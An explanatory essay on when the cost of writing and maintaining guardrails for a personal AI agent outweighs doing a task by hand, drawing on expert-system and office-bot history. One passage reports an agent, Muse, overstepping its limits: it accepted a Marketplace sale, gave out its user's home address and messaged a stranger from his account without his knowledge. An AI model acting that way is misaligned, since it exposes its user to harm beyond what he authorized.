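# When Limiting an AI Agent Costs More Than Doing the Task Yourself

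## How to count the cost of limiting an agent

A personalized AI agent acts for one person across their email, files, payments and other services. It plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and continues until it finishes the task or needs something from its user, whereas a chatbot answers questions. Meta released one such agent, Muse, in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Cowork does similar work with a person's files and applications.

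Anyone who hands work to an agent has to decide what it may and may not do. A guardrail is any limit on the agent, whether a rule, an instruction, a required approval or a technical barrier. The specification cost is the time and money spent writing guardrails and keeping them current as tools, tasks and wishes change. Upkeep is the recurring part of that cost. If the specification cost is high enough, the user would be better off doing the task by hand.

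Software developers already make a rough version of this comparison. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, 59% reported working without the agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. For 38%, a reason for working without it was that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task.

### One task and four kinds of guardrail

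Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains agents using the example of filing receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, categorizes the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent does not have the cap, so it may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the user agrees, it reads the policy and continues.

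The user can limit this agent with a standing rule, setting a whole type of action in advance, usually to "allow", "ask" or "never". Anthropic's apps offer this choice for each type of action, so a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse's users can also limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time.

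A written instruction is a limit in ordinary language that the agent reads along with the task, such as an order to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. It is easy to write, but it may depend entirely on the agent obeying it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and separates limits that rely on "best-effort compliance from the agent" from those that software or the user enforces.

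An approval prompt is a request for the user to allow or refuse one action while the agent is working. Prompts don't have to be written in advance, but each one takes the user a little time. A standing rule of "ask" produces approval prompts, so the two often occur together.

A technical barrier puts an action or a piece of data out of the agent's reach. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists several. Muse runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud, and it can use stored passwords without seeing them and pay with a card number that works only once. A separate program called Sentinel controls its internet access and either allows a proposed action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Meta built these barriers once for everybody, so an individual user spends almost no time on them.

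Standing rules and written instructions therefore take time at the start and at each revision, while approval prompts take time on every run. Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents tended toward extremes, either prompting the user often or having a model review the actions with little transparency or user control.

### Three options and the break-even count

The user can do the task themselves, delegate it with limits, or delegate it without limits. Eight quantities matter when comparing these options, and it helps to count everything in minutes of the user's time, converting money at whatever the user thinks an hour is worth.

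| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| W | time to write the guardrails | 120 minutes |
| m | upkeep per month | 15 minutes |
| T | months the guardrails stay in use | 12 |
| d | time to do the task yourself | 20 minutes |
| r | briefing the agent and checking its work, per run | 4 minutes |
| a | approval prompts per run | 2 |
| q | time per prompt | 0.5 minutes |
| h | expected loss per run from unwanted actions | 1 minute |

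You can estimate h by multiplying the chance of each unwanted action by the minutes the user would lose to it, then adding up the results. These actions include overreach, which is anything the agent does beyond what the user asked for or authorized. If a guardrail lets a harmful or unwanted action through, the time lost to this missed harm counts toward h. The time the user spends clearing a false block, where a guardrail stops a harmless action, counts toward r.

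Doing the task n times by hand costs nd minutes. Delegating it with limits costs W + mT, however often the task comes up, plus r + aq + h on every run. Delegation with limits is cheaper when

W + mT + n(r + aq + h) < nd

Collecting the terms in n gives the break-even count, the number of repetitions at which the two options cost the same:

n* = (W + mT) / (d − r − aq − h)

The denominator is the net time saved per run. If it is zero or negative, each run takes the user at least as long as doing the task by hand, and the user never recovers the time spent on the guardrails, however often the task is repeated. The per-run times in the table add up to six minutes, so this is true of every task that takes six minutes or less by hand.

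A learned norm, an unwritten standard of acceptable action that a model infers from data, is also appealing because it could bring W and m in the formula close to zero. The model's wrong guesses would cancel these savings if they raised h enough through missed harms, or r enough through false blocks.

### A worked example

The values in the table are invented, though two of them have some basis. *How Much Do Expense Reports Really Cost a Company?*, from the business-travel association GBTA, puts the average time for an expense report on a single hotel night at 20 minutes. GBTA's *New Study Reveals Pain Points in Expense Reporting* (2015) found that 19% of reports contain errors or missing information, which take another 18 minutes to correct. For approval prompts, participants in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took 142 seconds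 to approve or refuse 18 actions in a simulated day, or about 8 seconds per prompt. The table uses half a minute to include the time lost to the interruption, since Yan's participants were already looking at the screen.

Each run saves 20 − 4 − 1 − 1 = 14 minutes. The guardrails take 120 + 15 × 12 = 300 minutes over the year. Dividing 300 by 14 gives 21.4, so the user needs at least 22 runs that year to save time overall. Someone who files receipts every week saves 728 minutes on the runs, or 428 after subtracting the time spent on the guardrails. Someone who files them once a month saves only 168 minutes on the runs and loses 132 minutes overall.

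The monthly user never recovers the two hours of writing, because one run a month saves 14 minutes and upkeep takes 15. The weekly user saves about 61 minutes a month on the runs and, after upkeep, recovers the two hours before the end of the third month.

Upkeep can also eliminate the gain in the weekly case. If it rises from 15 minutes a month to 45, the guardrails take 660 minutes and the weekly gain shrinks from 428 to 68. The gain disappears at about 51 minutes a month. The time per prompt matters far less. Using Yan's 8 seconds instead of half a minute lowers the break-even count only from 22 to 21. Yan expects prompt savings to accumulate with use while rules are set up only once, but that holds only if m is close to zero.

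If the user drops the limits, then W, m and a become zero, and the expected loss rises from 1 to 9 minutes a run. Each run then saves 20 − 4 − 9 = 7 minutes, and the user has no fixed time investment to recover.

| Minutes gained in a year, compared with doing the task yourself | Weekly task (52 runs) | Monthly task (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate with limits, upkeep of 15 minutes a month | +428 | −132 |
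| Delegate with limits, upkeep of 45 minutes a month | +68 | −492 |
| Delegate without limits | +364 | +84 |

Limits save time overall on the weekly task but not on the monthly one. They lower the expected loss by 8 minutes a run and add 1 minute of prompts, for a net saving of 7 minutes, so the user needs 43 runs a year to recover the 300 minutes. Between 22 and 42 runs, delegating with limits is better than doing the task by hand but worse than delegating without limits. Even the weekly user saves only a little time with limits, and once upkeep passes about 20 minutes a month, going without them is better on average.

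An unreliable agent changes these figures quickly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who checks the AI's output and redoes the whole task after finding an error. If the agent fails at the receipts one time in five and the user then files them by hand, r rises by 4 minutes on average and the break-even count rises from 22 to 30. The user can often salvage part of the failed attempt, but in the paper's model, reducing the effort of redoing the work by a fifth hardly changed the worker's choices.

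### Earlier versions of this accounting

This reasoning predates AI agents. Blackwell's 2002 paper *First Steps in Programming* proposed a model called attention investment to explain when computer users will automate a chore and when they will do it themselves. Blackwell counted any activity as programming if a person specifies future behavior instead of acting directly on what they can see. By that definition, setting a video recorder is programming, and so is writing a rule for an agent.

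The model has four quantities. Cost is the attention it takes to get the work done. Investment is the attention a person spends in the hope of a reward, and pay-off is the reduction in future cost. Risk is the probability that the investment will bring no pay-off or will create new costs. Blackwell pointed out the irony that programming may take more effort than the manual operation it replaces. For example, a person may stay up late to press "record" because they are not sure the timer will work or cannot be bothered to learn how to set it.

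Blackwell tested the model on a simulated user who has to correct a repeated misspelling. The user can fix each instance by hand, which is slow but safe, or set up a search-and-replace command, which may alter the wrong text or miss some variants. The simulated user first scans the document to judge how much work there is, and switches to search-and-replace only when the expected return looks better. With a short document, it may never switch. Blackwell counts the attention used in scanning, which the break-even formula leaves out. A user who spends half an hour estimating r and h for a monthly task has used more than a third of the 84 minutes that delegating without limits would gain.

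An earlier paper, Blackwell and Green's *Investment of Attention as an Analytic Approach to Cognitive Dimensions*, describes a man who starts to dial a colleague on an unfamiliar phone, then stops to wonder whether he will call that number often enough to make a quick-dial code worthwhile. He is estimating n, the number of calls he will make, and comparing it with n*.

*The Futzing Fraction*, a blog essay from August 2025, applies similar arithmetic to generative AI. Its formula is FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H). The letters differ from those above. W is the time to write one prompt, I is the time the model takes, C is the time to check the output, and E is the price of the service converted into time. P is the probability that one attempt gives a usable result, and H is the time a person needs without AI. A result above 1 means the AI takes more time than it saves.

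In the essay's example, a task that takes 45 minutes by hand needs 5 minutes of prompting, 1 of waiting and 5 of checking per delegated attempt. The futzing fraction, which is r divided by d in the terms used here, is 0.49 if half the attempts succeed, 0.98 if one in four does, and 1.22 if one in five does. Unrestricted delegation saves time only when the fraction is below 1, and that is before counting harm or guardrails. The essay argues that people will underestimate the checking time (C) and overestimate the success rate (P), because they remember the prompt that saved four hours and forget the ten-minute attempts that failed.

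*Why AI agents aren't adopted widely*, a post on the blog Inverted Passion, does include harm. It defines net delegation value as the work avoided minus discovery, briefing, supervision, recovery and perceived risk. It argues that the benefits do not outweigh the costs for most personal tasks, but that delegation is more worthwhile for coding and other clear, repeatable work. The formula omits upkeep and the number of times a task is repeated, so it cannot distinguish a weekly task from a monthly one. Its last term is the risk the user perceives, which helps to explain whether people adopt agents but may be far from the actual h.

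Better models should lower some of these costs more than others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating a task is worthwhile only when a machine can do it cheaply and a human can afford to verify the result. Abundant computing power lowers the cost of automation, but verification depends on scarce human time and experience. A better agent may need less briefing and cause less harm, yet the checking included in r could stay much the same.

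### When a prompt is worth its cost

An approval prompt adds q to a run and may lower h, because the user can refuse a bad action. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research analyzed this tradeoff in 1999 for LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to schedule meetings. According to his paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted an appointment. The expected value of acting was p times the value of a wanted action plus (1 − p) times the value of an unwanted one. LookOut calculated the expected values of asking and doing nothing similarly, then chose the option with the highest value. This produced two thresholds for p. LookOut waited below the lower one, asked between them, and acted above the upper one.

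The same reasoning applies to time. If a prompt takes half a minute and an unwanted action takes an hour to undo, asking first saves time on average when the chance that the action is unwanted exceeds 1 in 120. This assumes that the user reads the prompt and answers correctly, which becomes doubtful with many prompts because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers one after another. Meta's executives told Axios that frequent requests can lead people to approve by reflex.

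*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the calculation from a single action to a stream of actions. If errors do not build on each other, it is best to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of review, and otherwise to review none. If unreviewed errors lead to further errors, reviewing some actions is worthwhile even when the harm from each is below the cost of checking it. When the harm is a third of the review cost, it is best to review about a fifth of actions; when it is 0.8 of the review cost, it is best to review nearly all. These figures come from a conceptual model, not from measurements of agents.

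The time per prompt also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents that share one human, so every answer delays the other tasks waiting for that person. The paper recommends penalizing each question by the attention it uses, and letting agents keep working after they ask and withdraw a question if they resolve it themselves. A user with five agents would then have a higher q than a user with one, even if each prompt took the same few seconds to read.

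### Rare, large losses

The average h can hide a loss much larger than the task. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, reported that Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a buyer he did not know was outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and given out his home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying that Robb was there.

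Meta says Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Someone writing rules could easily overlook giving an address to a buyer, because it is an ordinary step in selling something for pickup.

Suppose that the example's average loss of 1 minute per run with limits comes entirely from accidents that happen once in every 500 runs and lose the user 500 minutes each. In a year of weekly runs, about nine users in ten have no accident and gain 480 minutes. A user who has one accident ends the year 20 minutes behind. Without limits, the average loss is 9 minutes per run, so if accidents are just as frequent, each one loses the user 4,500 minutes, or 75 hours. The nine in ten who have no accident gain 832 minutes, compared with 480 with limits. Based on their own experience, they will conclude that limits waste time, and most of them will have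 no accident to change their minds for years.

A person might reasonably accept a lower average gain to avoid the 75-hour loss, much as people buy insurance, but people may also be too cautious. The simulation by Blackwell and Green assumed, based on a finding from psychology, that people give extra weight to severe outcomes even when they are unlikely. Someone who has just read about the keyboard may overestimate h, while someone with a year of uneventful runs may set it at zero. Some harms, such as a stranger knowing where someone lives, are also hard to express in minutes.

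### One rule for many tasks

So far, the calculation has counted all the guardrails against a single task. But the user only has to write a rule against sharing a home address once for it to cover selling a keyboard, booking a repair and answering a survey. When several tasks share the same guardrails, the user can add up the savings from all the tasks before subtracting W + mT. Two monthly tasks like the one in the example save 336 minutes a year, which turns the loss of 132 minutes into a gain of 36. With four such tasks the gain is 372 minutes, slightly more than the 336 gained by delegating all four without limits.

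This favors broad rules. Yan's participants based their rules on consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, so that one rule applied across different tools. But a broad rule fits each case less closely, a problem lawyers also face when choosing between precise rules and general standards. The poor fit causes false blocks, missed harms or extra prompts, and exceptions make the rule more work to maintain.

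A company can spread the work of writing rules further by setting one rule for all its customers. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. It would suit many travelers and take none of their time. But it would block a customer who books through a specialist travel service, and it would permit too much for one who never wants to share passport details. Those customers have to write their own rule and bear all of W themselves.

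## Expert systems: the cost of getting rules out of experts and keeping them right

Organizations paid people to write and maintain rules for computers long before AI agents existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, many of those rules went into expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, such as choosing the parts of a computer or interpreting a blood test. Writing these rules is much like writing guardrails for an agent, because a person has to foresee a situation and state what should happen in it, although most expert-system rules state what the program should conclude rather than what it may do. Some expert systems stayed in use for years, long enough to show how the writing and upkeep costs in the break-even formula change as the number of rules grows.

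### How the rules work

An expert system consists mainly of a knowledge base, which holds if-then rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to the facts of a case. A well-documented example is R1, later called XCON, which the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used from January 1980 to configure its VAX-11 machines. Given a customer's order, it worked out which parts were missing or needed replacing, then drew diagrams showing where the 90 or so components should go.

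*The Formative Years*, John McDermott's account of building R1 at Carnegie-Mellon University, explains how the program applied its rules. R1's working memory described the order and the configuration so far. On each cycle, the inference engine compared every rule with this memory, picked one whose conditions all held, and carried out its action. The action changed the memory, so different rules could apply on the next cycle. If two rules applied and one matched every fact the other did and more, the engine picked that more specific rule. R1 had finished a subtask when none of the rules for it still applied.

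The rules were narrow. One had eight conditions, including that R1 was placing a certain type of module, that the next module was a multiplexer, and that a suitable board had enough free slots. If all eight held, R1 then checked whether there was panel space for the multiplexer. Configuring one order typically took 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step.

### Why experts could not simply write the rules down

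Edward Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford built some of the first expert systems, argued that the systems' power came more from the knowledge in them than from any particular method of reasoning. But that knowledge was hard to collect, a problem he called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) attributes the bottleneck to experts who are unavailable, unwilling, or unable to articulate everything relevant they know. A company can pay for more of a busy expert's time, but that does not help if the expert cannot put the knowledge into words.

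Once the first version of R1 could configure simple orders, McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder ones that it had about half the knowledge it needed, but it had only a third. Handling special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task. The experts insisted that they had explained everything about two subtasks, so McDermott wrote those parts as ordinary code, but the experts were wrong. They could identify what was missing only when they saw R1 make a mistake, and one mistake often led to several new rules.

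Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, offered an explanation based on the maintenance of a medical expert system. In their view, experts justify why a decision is correct and never report how they reached it. The justification varies with the context in which they give it. It is accurate and adequate in that context but causes trouble when someone turns it into a general rule. A user who refuses an agent's purchase because "it costs too much" may mean too much for this shop or this month. A fixed spending limit based on that remark would block other purchases that the user wants.

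People may not even recognize their own rules later. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (Menzies, 1996) describes an experiment by Shaw in which geologists built knowledge bases on the same subject, then reviewed one another's and, after twelve weeks, their own. One geologist understood only three-fifths of her own knowledge base and agreed with a colleague's 8.3% of the time.

Ready-made components might spare people some of this work. In a study by Marques and colleagues, developers built applications in 1 to 17 days with a kit of 13 reusable problem-solving methods, compared with 63 to 250 days without it. Menzies, who also reviews this study, doubts the comparison because it did not properly control for what the developers produced. In another experiment, by Corbridge and colleagues, people extracted medical knowledge from transcripts of a doctor interviewing a patient. A mature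 guide to the structure of diagnosis helped them no more than a deliberately vague one.

### XCON: heavy upkeep spread over many orders

Digital sold its computers with so many options that most orders were one of a kind, and its earlier attempts to automate configuration had failed. McDermott estimated that it took less than one person-year to bring R1, an expert system for configuring these orders, into regular use. Most of the work came afterwards. Polit, a Digital employee, judged in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

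| Date | Rules in R1/XCON | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype, after three person-months |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for formal testing |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a rewrite that took four person-months |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 models made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

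Before Digital started using R1, six experts checked its work on 50 orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. The review took about 58 hours, or nearly 350 person-hours if all six took part throughout. The experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and were impressed.

R1 did less well in daily use. From May to December 1980, plant staff reported problems with about 40% of orders, although Digital had expected R1 to configure at least 90% correctly by then. The reports were split fairly evenly among five causes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected about 16% of orders. Input errors and misunderstandings led to reports on about another 16%, and someone had to investigate those too.

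R1 gained about 350 rules in the second half of 1980. Only about 100 of them filled gaps that the problem reports had revealed, while the other 250 met new demands. About 50 of those dealt with incomplete orders. R1 added any missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it, but the plants assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so they could not use R1's diagrams for about a fifth of orders. Another 100 rules let R1 plan the layout of the customer's room, and 100 more let it follow special instructions for large customers.

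Digital planned a team of 12 for the first year, including five people to maintain the program and three to collect component data. The maintainers needed about three months to learn the rule language. According to Polit, about a year passed before the team could take over from Carnegie-Mellon, and even then it had no time to look after a second expert system. Digital eventually trained maintainers through a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

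The 1987 figures come from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). If half of 6,200 rules change every year, the team has to revise about a dozen every working day. Digital kept introducing new options, so a correct rule could be wrong a few months later. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was writing its successor in a new rule language.

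In 1981 McDermott had been more optimistic, reporting that R1 could gain new capabilities with almost no change to its existing rules. R1 then had 850 rules, about a seventh of its later size. But it had already needed one rewrite, because adding rules piecemeal had left many redundant, and McDermott expected more rewrites. A user who adds a guardrail after every unpleasant surprise will probably face a similar cleanup on a smaller scale.

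Digital could afford this because it had so many orders. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University lecture page, reports that XCon had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, saving an estimated $25 million a year. That works out to about 12,000 orders a year and a saving of roughly $2,000 on each.

If each of the 12 people on the team cost Digital $100,000 a year, the team would cost $1.2 million a year, or $100 per order, and would pay for itself at 600 orders a year. A team ten times as large would pay for itself at 6,000 orders, half of Digital's actual volume. The savings estimate could therefore be much too high without changing the conclusion.

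But upkeep depended mainly on how often the products changed, so fewer orders would not have reduced it much. A manufacturer with the same catalog and only 100 orders a year would save $200,000 and still need the $1.2 million team. Someone with a personalized agent resembles that manufacturer more than Digital, because apps and services change just as often whether the agent files one receipt a month or a hundred.

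### GARVAN-ES1: growing rules in an unchanging laboratory

XCON needed much of its upkeep because of new products, but GARVAN-ES1 needed constant revision even without them. GARVAN-ES1 was a system at the Garvan Institute in Sydney that added clinical comments to thyroid test reports to help general practitioners manage their patients. It was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use, and Richards reports that its developers maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989.

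According to Menzies, maintenance never stopped. Even after years of it, there was always another major error to correct or significant addition to make, and rules that started out simple became long and confusing. The laboratory equipment that supplied the system's data did not change in all that time, so maintenance should have tapered off as the rules neared completion. But the knowledge base's growth fitted a straight line about as well as a curve that slowly levels off. The system went out of service before anyone could tell which fit was correct, but even if growth was levelling off, the rules would have taken years to complete.

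Much of this work concerned a minority of reports. In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton used a set of GARVAN-ES1 cases in which "no comment" was the right answer 77.3% of the time, so a program with no rules would have been right equally often. The rules could improve only the remaining 22.7%, and once they covered the common conditions, each new rule was likely to affect very few patients.

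Menzies cites an experiment by Catlett that measured a similar diminishing return in rules learned from data. For eleven problems, Catlett used an algorithm to build decision trees, which are branching sets of if-then rules, from either all the training examples or a random half. The trees built from all the examples were always more accurate, but on average their error was only 0.97% lower and they were 53% larger. Learning the rules from data saves the experts' time, but anyone checking them has much more to read for a small gain in accuracy.

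Changing a rule could also make correct answers wrong. Preston, Compton and colleagues, in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, give the example of TSH, a hormone measurement that laboratories use to assess the pituitary gland. Suppose the knowledge base counts any result above 6 as high, and so gives the wrong comment for a patient with a result of 6.5 whose other results are also borderline. Raising the limit to 8 would correct that patient's report. It would also affect every other rule that mentions a high TSH, including rules that had been giving correct comments for patients with results between 6 and 8.

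Adding a rule may be no safer than changing existing ones. If an inference engine applies the more specific of two matching rules, as R1's did, a new rule can override an old one in cases the new rule's writer never considered. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* concludes that new rules were very easy to add to such systems but "invariably affected the prior performance of the system". Some conflicts cause no trouble, though. Menzies mentions five expert systems in use that worked despite numerous logical errors, apparently because the faulty combinations never came up in daily work.

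### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen responded with a method called ripple-down rules, in which an expert never edits or deletes a rule, but corrects a wrong answer by adding an exception to the rule that gave it. The program also stores the case that prompted each rule, called its cornerstone case, so that it can check later additions against that case.

Richards explains the method with animals. Suppose the program has seen a frog and a leopard. Rule 1 identifies anything that croaks as a frog. If rule 1 does not apply, rule 2 identifies anything with black spots as a leopard. The next animal is a toad, which croaks and has black spots and short back legs.

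1. The program applies rule 1 and answers "frog".
2. The expert sees the mistake and enters the right answer, "toad".
3. The program compares the toad with the cornerstone case of rule 1, the frog, and lists the differences, which include the short back legs.
4. The expert picks the short back legs. The program attaches rule 3 to rule 1 as an exception: if an animal that croaks has short back legs, it is a toad.
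5. The program checks the stored frog again. Its record does not mention short back legs, so rule 3 does not apply and the answer is still "frog".

The correction cannot affect leopards, because the program checks rule 3 only for animals that croak. If the program later wrongly labels a black panther as a leopard, the expert can attach an exception to rule 2 in the same way. The expert only has to say how this animal differs from that one, without ever defining a toad. Compton and Jansen found that experts could give this kind of justification accurately.

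The expert can solve the TSH problem in a similar way, by keeping the definition of "high" and adding an exception to the one rule that gave the wrong comment. The new limit of 8 then applies only to that rule.

The check does not cover every past case, because the program stores only the cases that prompt a correction and keeps no record of most cases it got right. If the program had earlier seen an unusual frog with short back legs, rule 1 would have identified it correctly and the program would not have stored it. After the correction, the program would classify the next such frog as a toad, and the check would not catch the error. Preston and colleagues therefore promise only that the system will maintain its performance on the stored cases.

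A later version of the program can give several answers at once, demonstrated with advice on what to wear and carry in different weather. One rule recommends a raincoat whenever rainfall is high. On a hot, wet day with little wind, the user would rather wear shorts and carry an umbrella, so the user adds a rule for the shorts, a rule for the umbrella, and a "stopping rule" that cancels the raincoat when it is hot. A new rule in this version could apply to many stored cases, so the program shows the user a conflicting case, asks for another condition to distinguish it, and repeats this until no conflict remains. Experts usually had a precise enough rule after seeing two or three cases.

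A user could limit an agent in much the same way, without having to think of every exception in advance. A standing rule might let the agent accept any meeting invitation, and the user could add an exception for anything before nine after the first unwelcome breakfast meeting.

### PEIRS: a pathologist who maintained the rules

PEIRS, which followed GARVAN-ES1 and covered a wider range of pathology reports, put ripple-down rules into daily use. Kang and colleagues report that it grew from about 200 rules to about 1,800, and that an expert added all of them. The project needed a programmer only to set up the structure of the data.

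After nine months of operation, PEIRS had more than 950 rules. A staff pathologist added four or five each working day alongside ordinary duties. Even at ten minutes per rule, that would take less than an hour a day. *Ripple down rules*, which introduced PEIRS, describes building the system as "the minor daily task for the expert of correcting wrong interpretations".

XCON's maintainers had to revise about a dozen rules a day, and Digital eventually trained maintainers for about a year. However, PEIRS had the easier task of assigning comments to finished test results, whereas XCON had to assemble a whole computer step by step. In 1996, researchers were still developing ripple-down tools for construction tasks like XCON's. Judging whether an agent may take a particular action is more like commenting on test results, since there are only a few possible answers, such as "allow", "ask" or "never".

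Ripple-down rules made upkeep easier but did not end it. Menzies reports that the users of PEIRS made maintenance a permanent item in their budget. They expected an expert to review the program's output and change some of the rules every day, with no end date.

Kang and colleagues also compared the method with machine learning, using cases from chess, tic-tac-toe and GARVAN-ES1. They replaced the human expert with a program that corrected errors as they arose, and tested the resulting rules on the last quarter of the cases. In chess, these rules at first made fewer errors than a learning algorithm's, but the algorithm caught up after about 40% of the cases. With many cases, the algorithm made slightly fewer errors overall. When the simulated expert chose distinguishing features at random, its rules did worse than the algorithm's.

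The comparison somewhat favors the corrected rules, because the simulated expert relied on a knowledge base built from all the cases, including the test cases. Still, it suggests that correcting a program by hand is most useful when there are few past decisions to learn from, as when someone has just started using an agent.

### Errors that nobody notices

People add a ripple-down rule when they notice a wrong answer. Noticing errors took little extra effort with PEIRS, because pathologists had to review the reports anyway. An experienced employee also checked R1's diagrams before technicians built anything from them. A user who delegates a task to stop thinking about it may not look at the result.

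Beamtree (2023), which sells RippleDown, a product based on the method, describes 12 laboratories that used 185 knowledge bases to process over 7.5 million reports between April and September 2011. The laboratories sent out 85.4% of the reports without a pathologist's check. They held back the rest either because the program did not recognize the pattern of results or because a pathologist had written a rule requiring a check.

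Pathologists still checked the remaining 14.6%, which was about 1.1 million reports, or 500 a day for each laboratory. The 85.4% measures how much checking the laboratories avoided, not how often the program was right. No pathologist saw those reports before they went out, so a mistake in one of them was less likely to lead to a new rule.

An agent's user has a similar blind spot. Users can easily notice when a limit wrongly blocks an action, because the task stops or the agent asks for help, but they may see no sign of a harmful action that the limits failed to block. A user who writes rules only in response to problems will therefore tend to loosen the limits that get in the way and leave the dangerous gaps open. A language model could draft the exception, but only after it or the user had found the error.

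*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that the program warn its user whenever a case differs from those it has seen before. The expert then doesn't have to write rules for situations that occur very rarely or never. For an agent, each warning would be an approval prompt, and a user who often tries new things would get many of them. But the prompt would at least come in time to prevent a mistake like giving the keyboard buyer a home address.

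## Office bots: savings promised, savings audited and the cost of repair

Most expert systems gave an answer and left the action to people. In the 2010s, offices began buying software that does the clerical work itself, known as robotic process automation (RPA). Each program, called a bot, repeats steps that someone has written out click by click, using the same screens a human worker would. Bots copy figures between applications, fill in forms and send routine emails, chores that people now give to personalized agents. US government inspectors have checked how many hours some of these bots saved, so the evidence does not come only from the companies that sell them.

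### How a bot works and why it breaks

Programmers can connect two applications so that they exchange data directly, but this takes work on both. A bot avoids that work by signing in and typing as an employee would. To create an invoice, it might copy the customer's name and the amount from a spreadsheet, paste them into an accounting form and submit it.

Someone first has to record every step employees take in the process, including what they do when information is missing. A trained specialist then scripts which part of the screen the bot uses at each step and what it does there. After testing, the company runs the bot on a schedule or lets an employee start it when needed.

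Mapping can be difficult even when a company has good written procedures. Deloitte, a consulting firm that helps companies set up bots, ran a survey in 2017. Its report, *The robots are ready. Are you?*, warns that a process that looks standard on paper often differs between countries or departments. The companies that had gone furthest with bots named standardizing the process as their main challenge. R1's experts also had trouble giving a complete account of their work.

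The bot depends on the screens staying the same. Its script may identify a button by its label, its position or its place in the page's code. If an update moves the button or renames a field, an employee will find it, but the bot may stop or carry on with the wrong field. Carrying on is worse because nobody may notice the errors for months.

### Two pilot projects that went no further

For *Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models*, Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues (2024) interviewed leaders at a hospital and at a large company that sells to other businesses. Both organizations had spent at least a year piloting bots and decided not to extend the pilot to other work.

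The hospital wanted to automate some of the work of getting paid by insurers, such as checking whether a patient's insurance covers a treatment. Its bot took about 18 months and tens of thousands of dollars to develop. Staff and the vendor consulted repeatedly to reduce each process to actions that were always correct. The finished bot handled two narrow processes for one insurer and one department, saving about a fifth of one full-time position.

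Updates to the hospital's record system broke the bot every quarter, and insurers kept changing their websites. To make the bot more reliable, the hospital eventually built a custom connection, the kind of programming that bots are supposed to make unnecessary. It also paid the vendor to supervise the bot, while its own managers still reviewed the output. If a full-time position costs $100,000 a year, the bot saved $20,000 of staff time a year, before subtracting the vendor's fee and the cost of the managers' time.

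The other company did much better. It used a bot to process customers' invoices, and after a year of development five people could do work that had taken 20. The company paid the vendor $150,000 and outside consultants $100,000, and three employees helped connect the bot to existing systems. If those three worked on it full-time for a year, at $100,000 per position, the set-up would come to about $550,000. Two people then monitored the bot. Even if these two were in addition to the five, the company saved 13 positions, or $1.3 million a year, and recovered its set-up costs in about five months.

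The bot was 60% accurate at launch, and the company needed six more months to get it to 95%. A wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars. If each mistake cost $10,000 and nobody caught any of them, a 5% error rate would mean an average loss of $500 per invoice. An analyst might need 40 minutes to enter a contract by hand, or about $33 of work at $50 an hour. The bot was therefore worth using only with careful checking, and the company also hired an outside firm to review batches of the bot's work.

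Although the invoice bot recovered its costs quickly, the company's leaders found the project too painful to repeat. They thought bots could handle only about half of the other processes they wanted to automate, and a process with fewer invoices would have needed similar mapping for a smaller return. This evidence comes from two interviews in a paper that proposes a replacement for bots, so it may not be typical.

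### 13,644 hours claimed, 1,015 found

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) started its bot program in 2018. In March 2022, its technology office reported 14 bots in use, saving an estimated 13,644 hours of work a year. HUD's Office of Inspector General, which audits the department, then asked the offices that were supposed to be using them. Its report, *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), puts the real figures at seven bots in use and 1,015 hours saved, or 7% of the hours claimed.

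The technology office had not measured any savings. It added up estimates that other offices had made before development and did not correct them when plans changed.

| Bot | Hours a year claimed by HUD | Hours a year according to users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing open financial obligations | 9,100 | 952 | Finished, never used |
| Emailing a survey to grant recipients | 2,100 | 24 | Finished, never used |
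| Internal billing (three bots) | 1,500 | 501 | In use |
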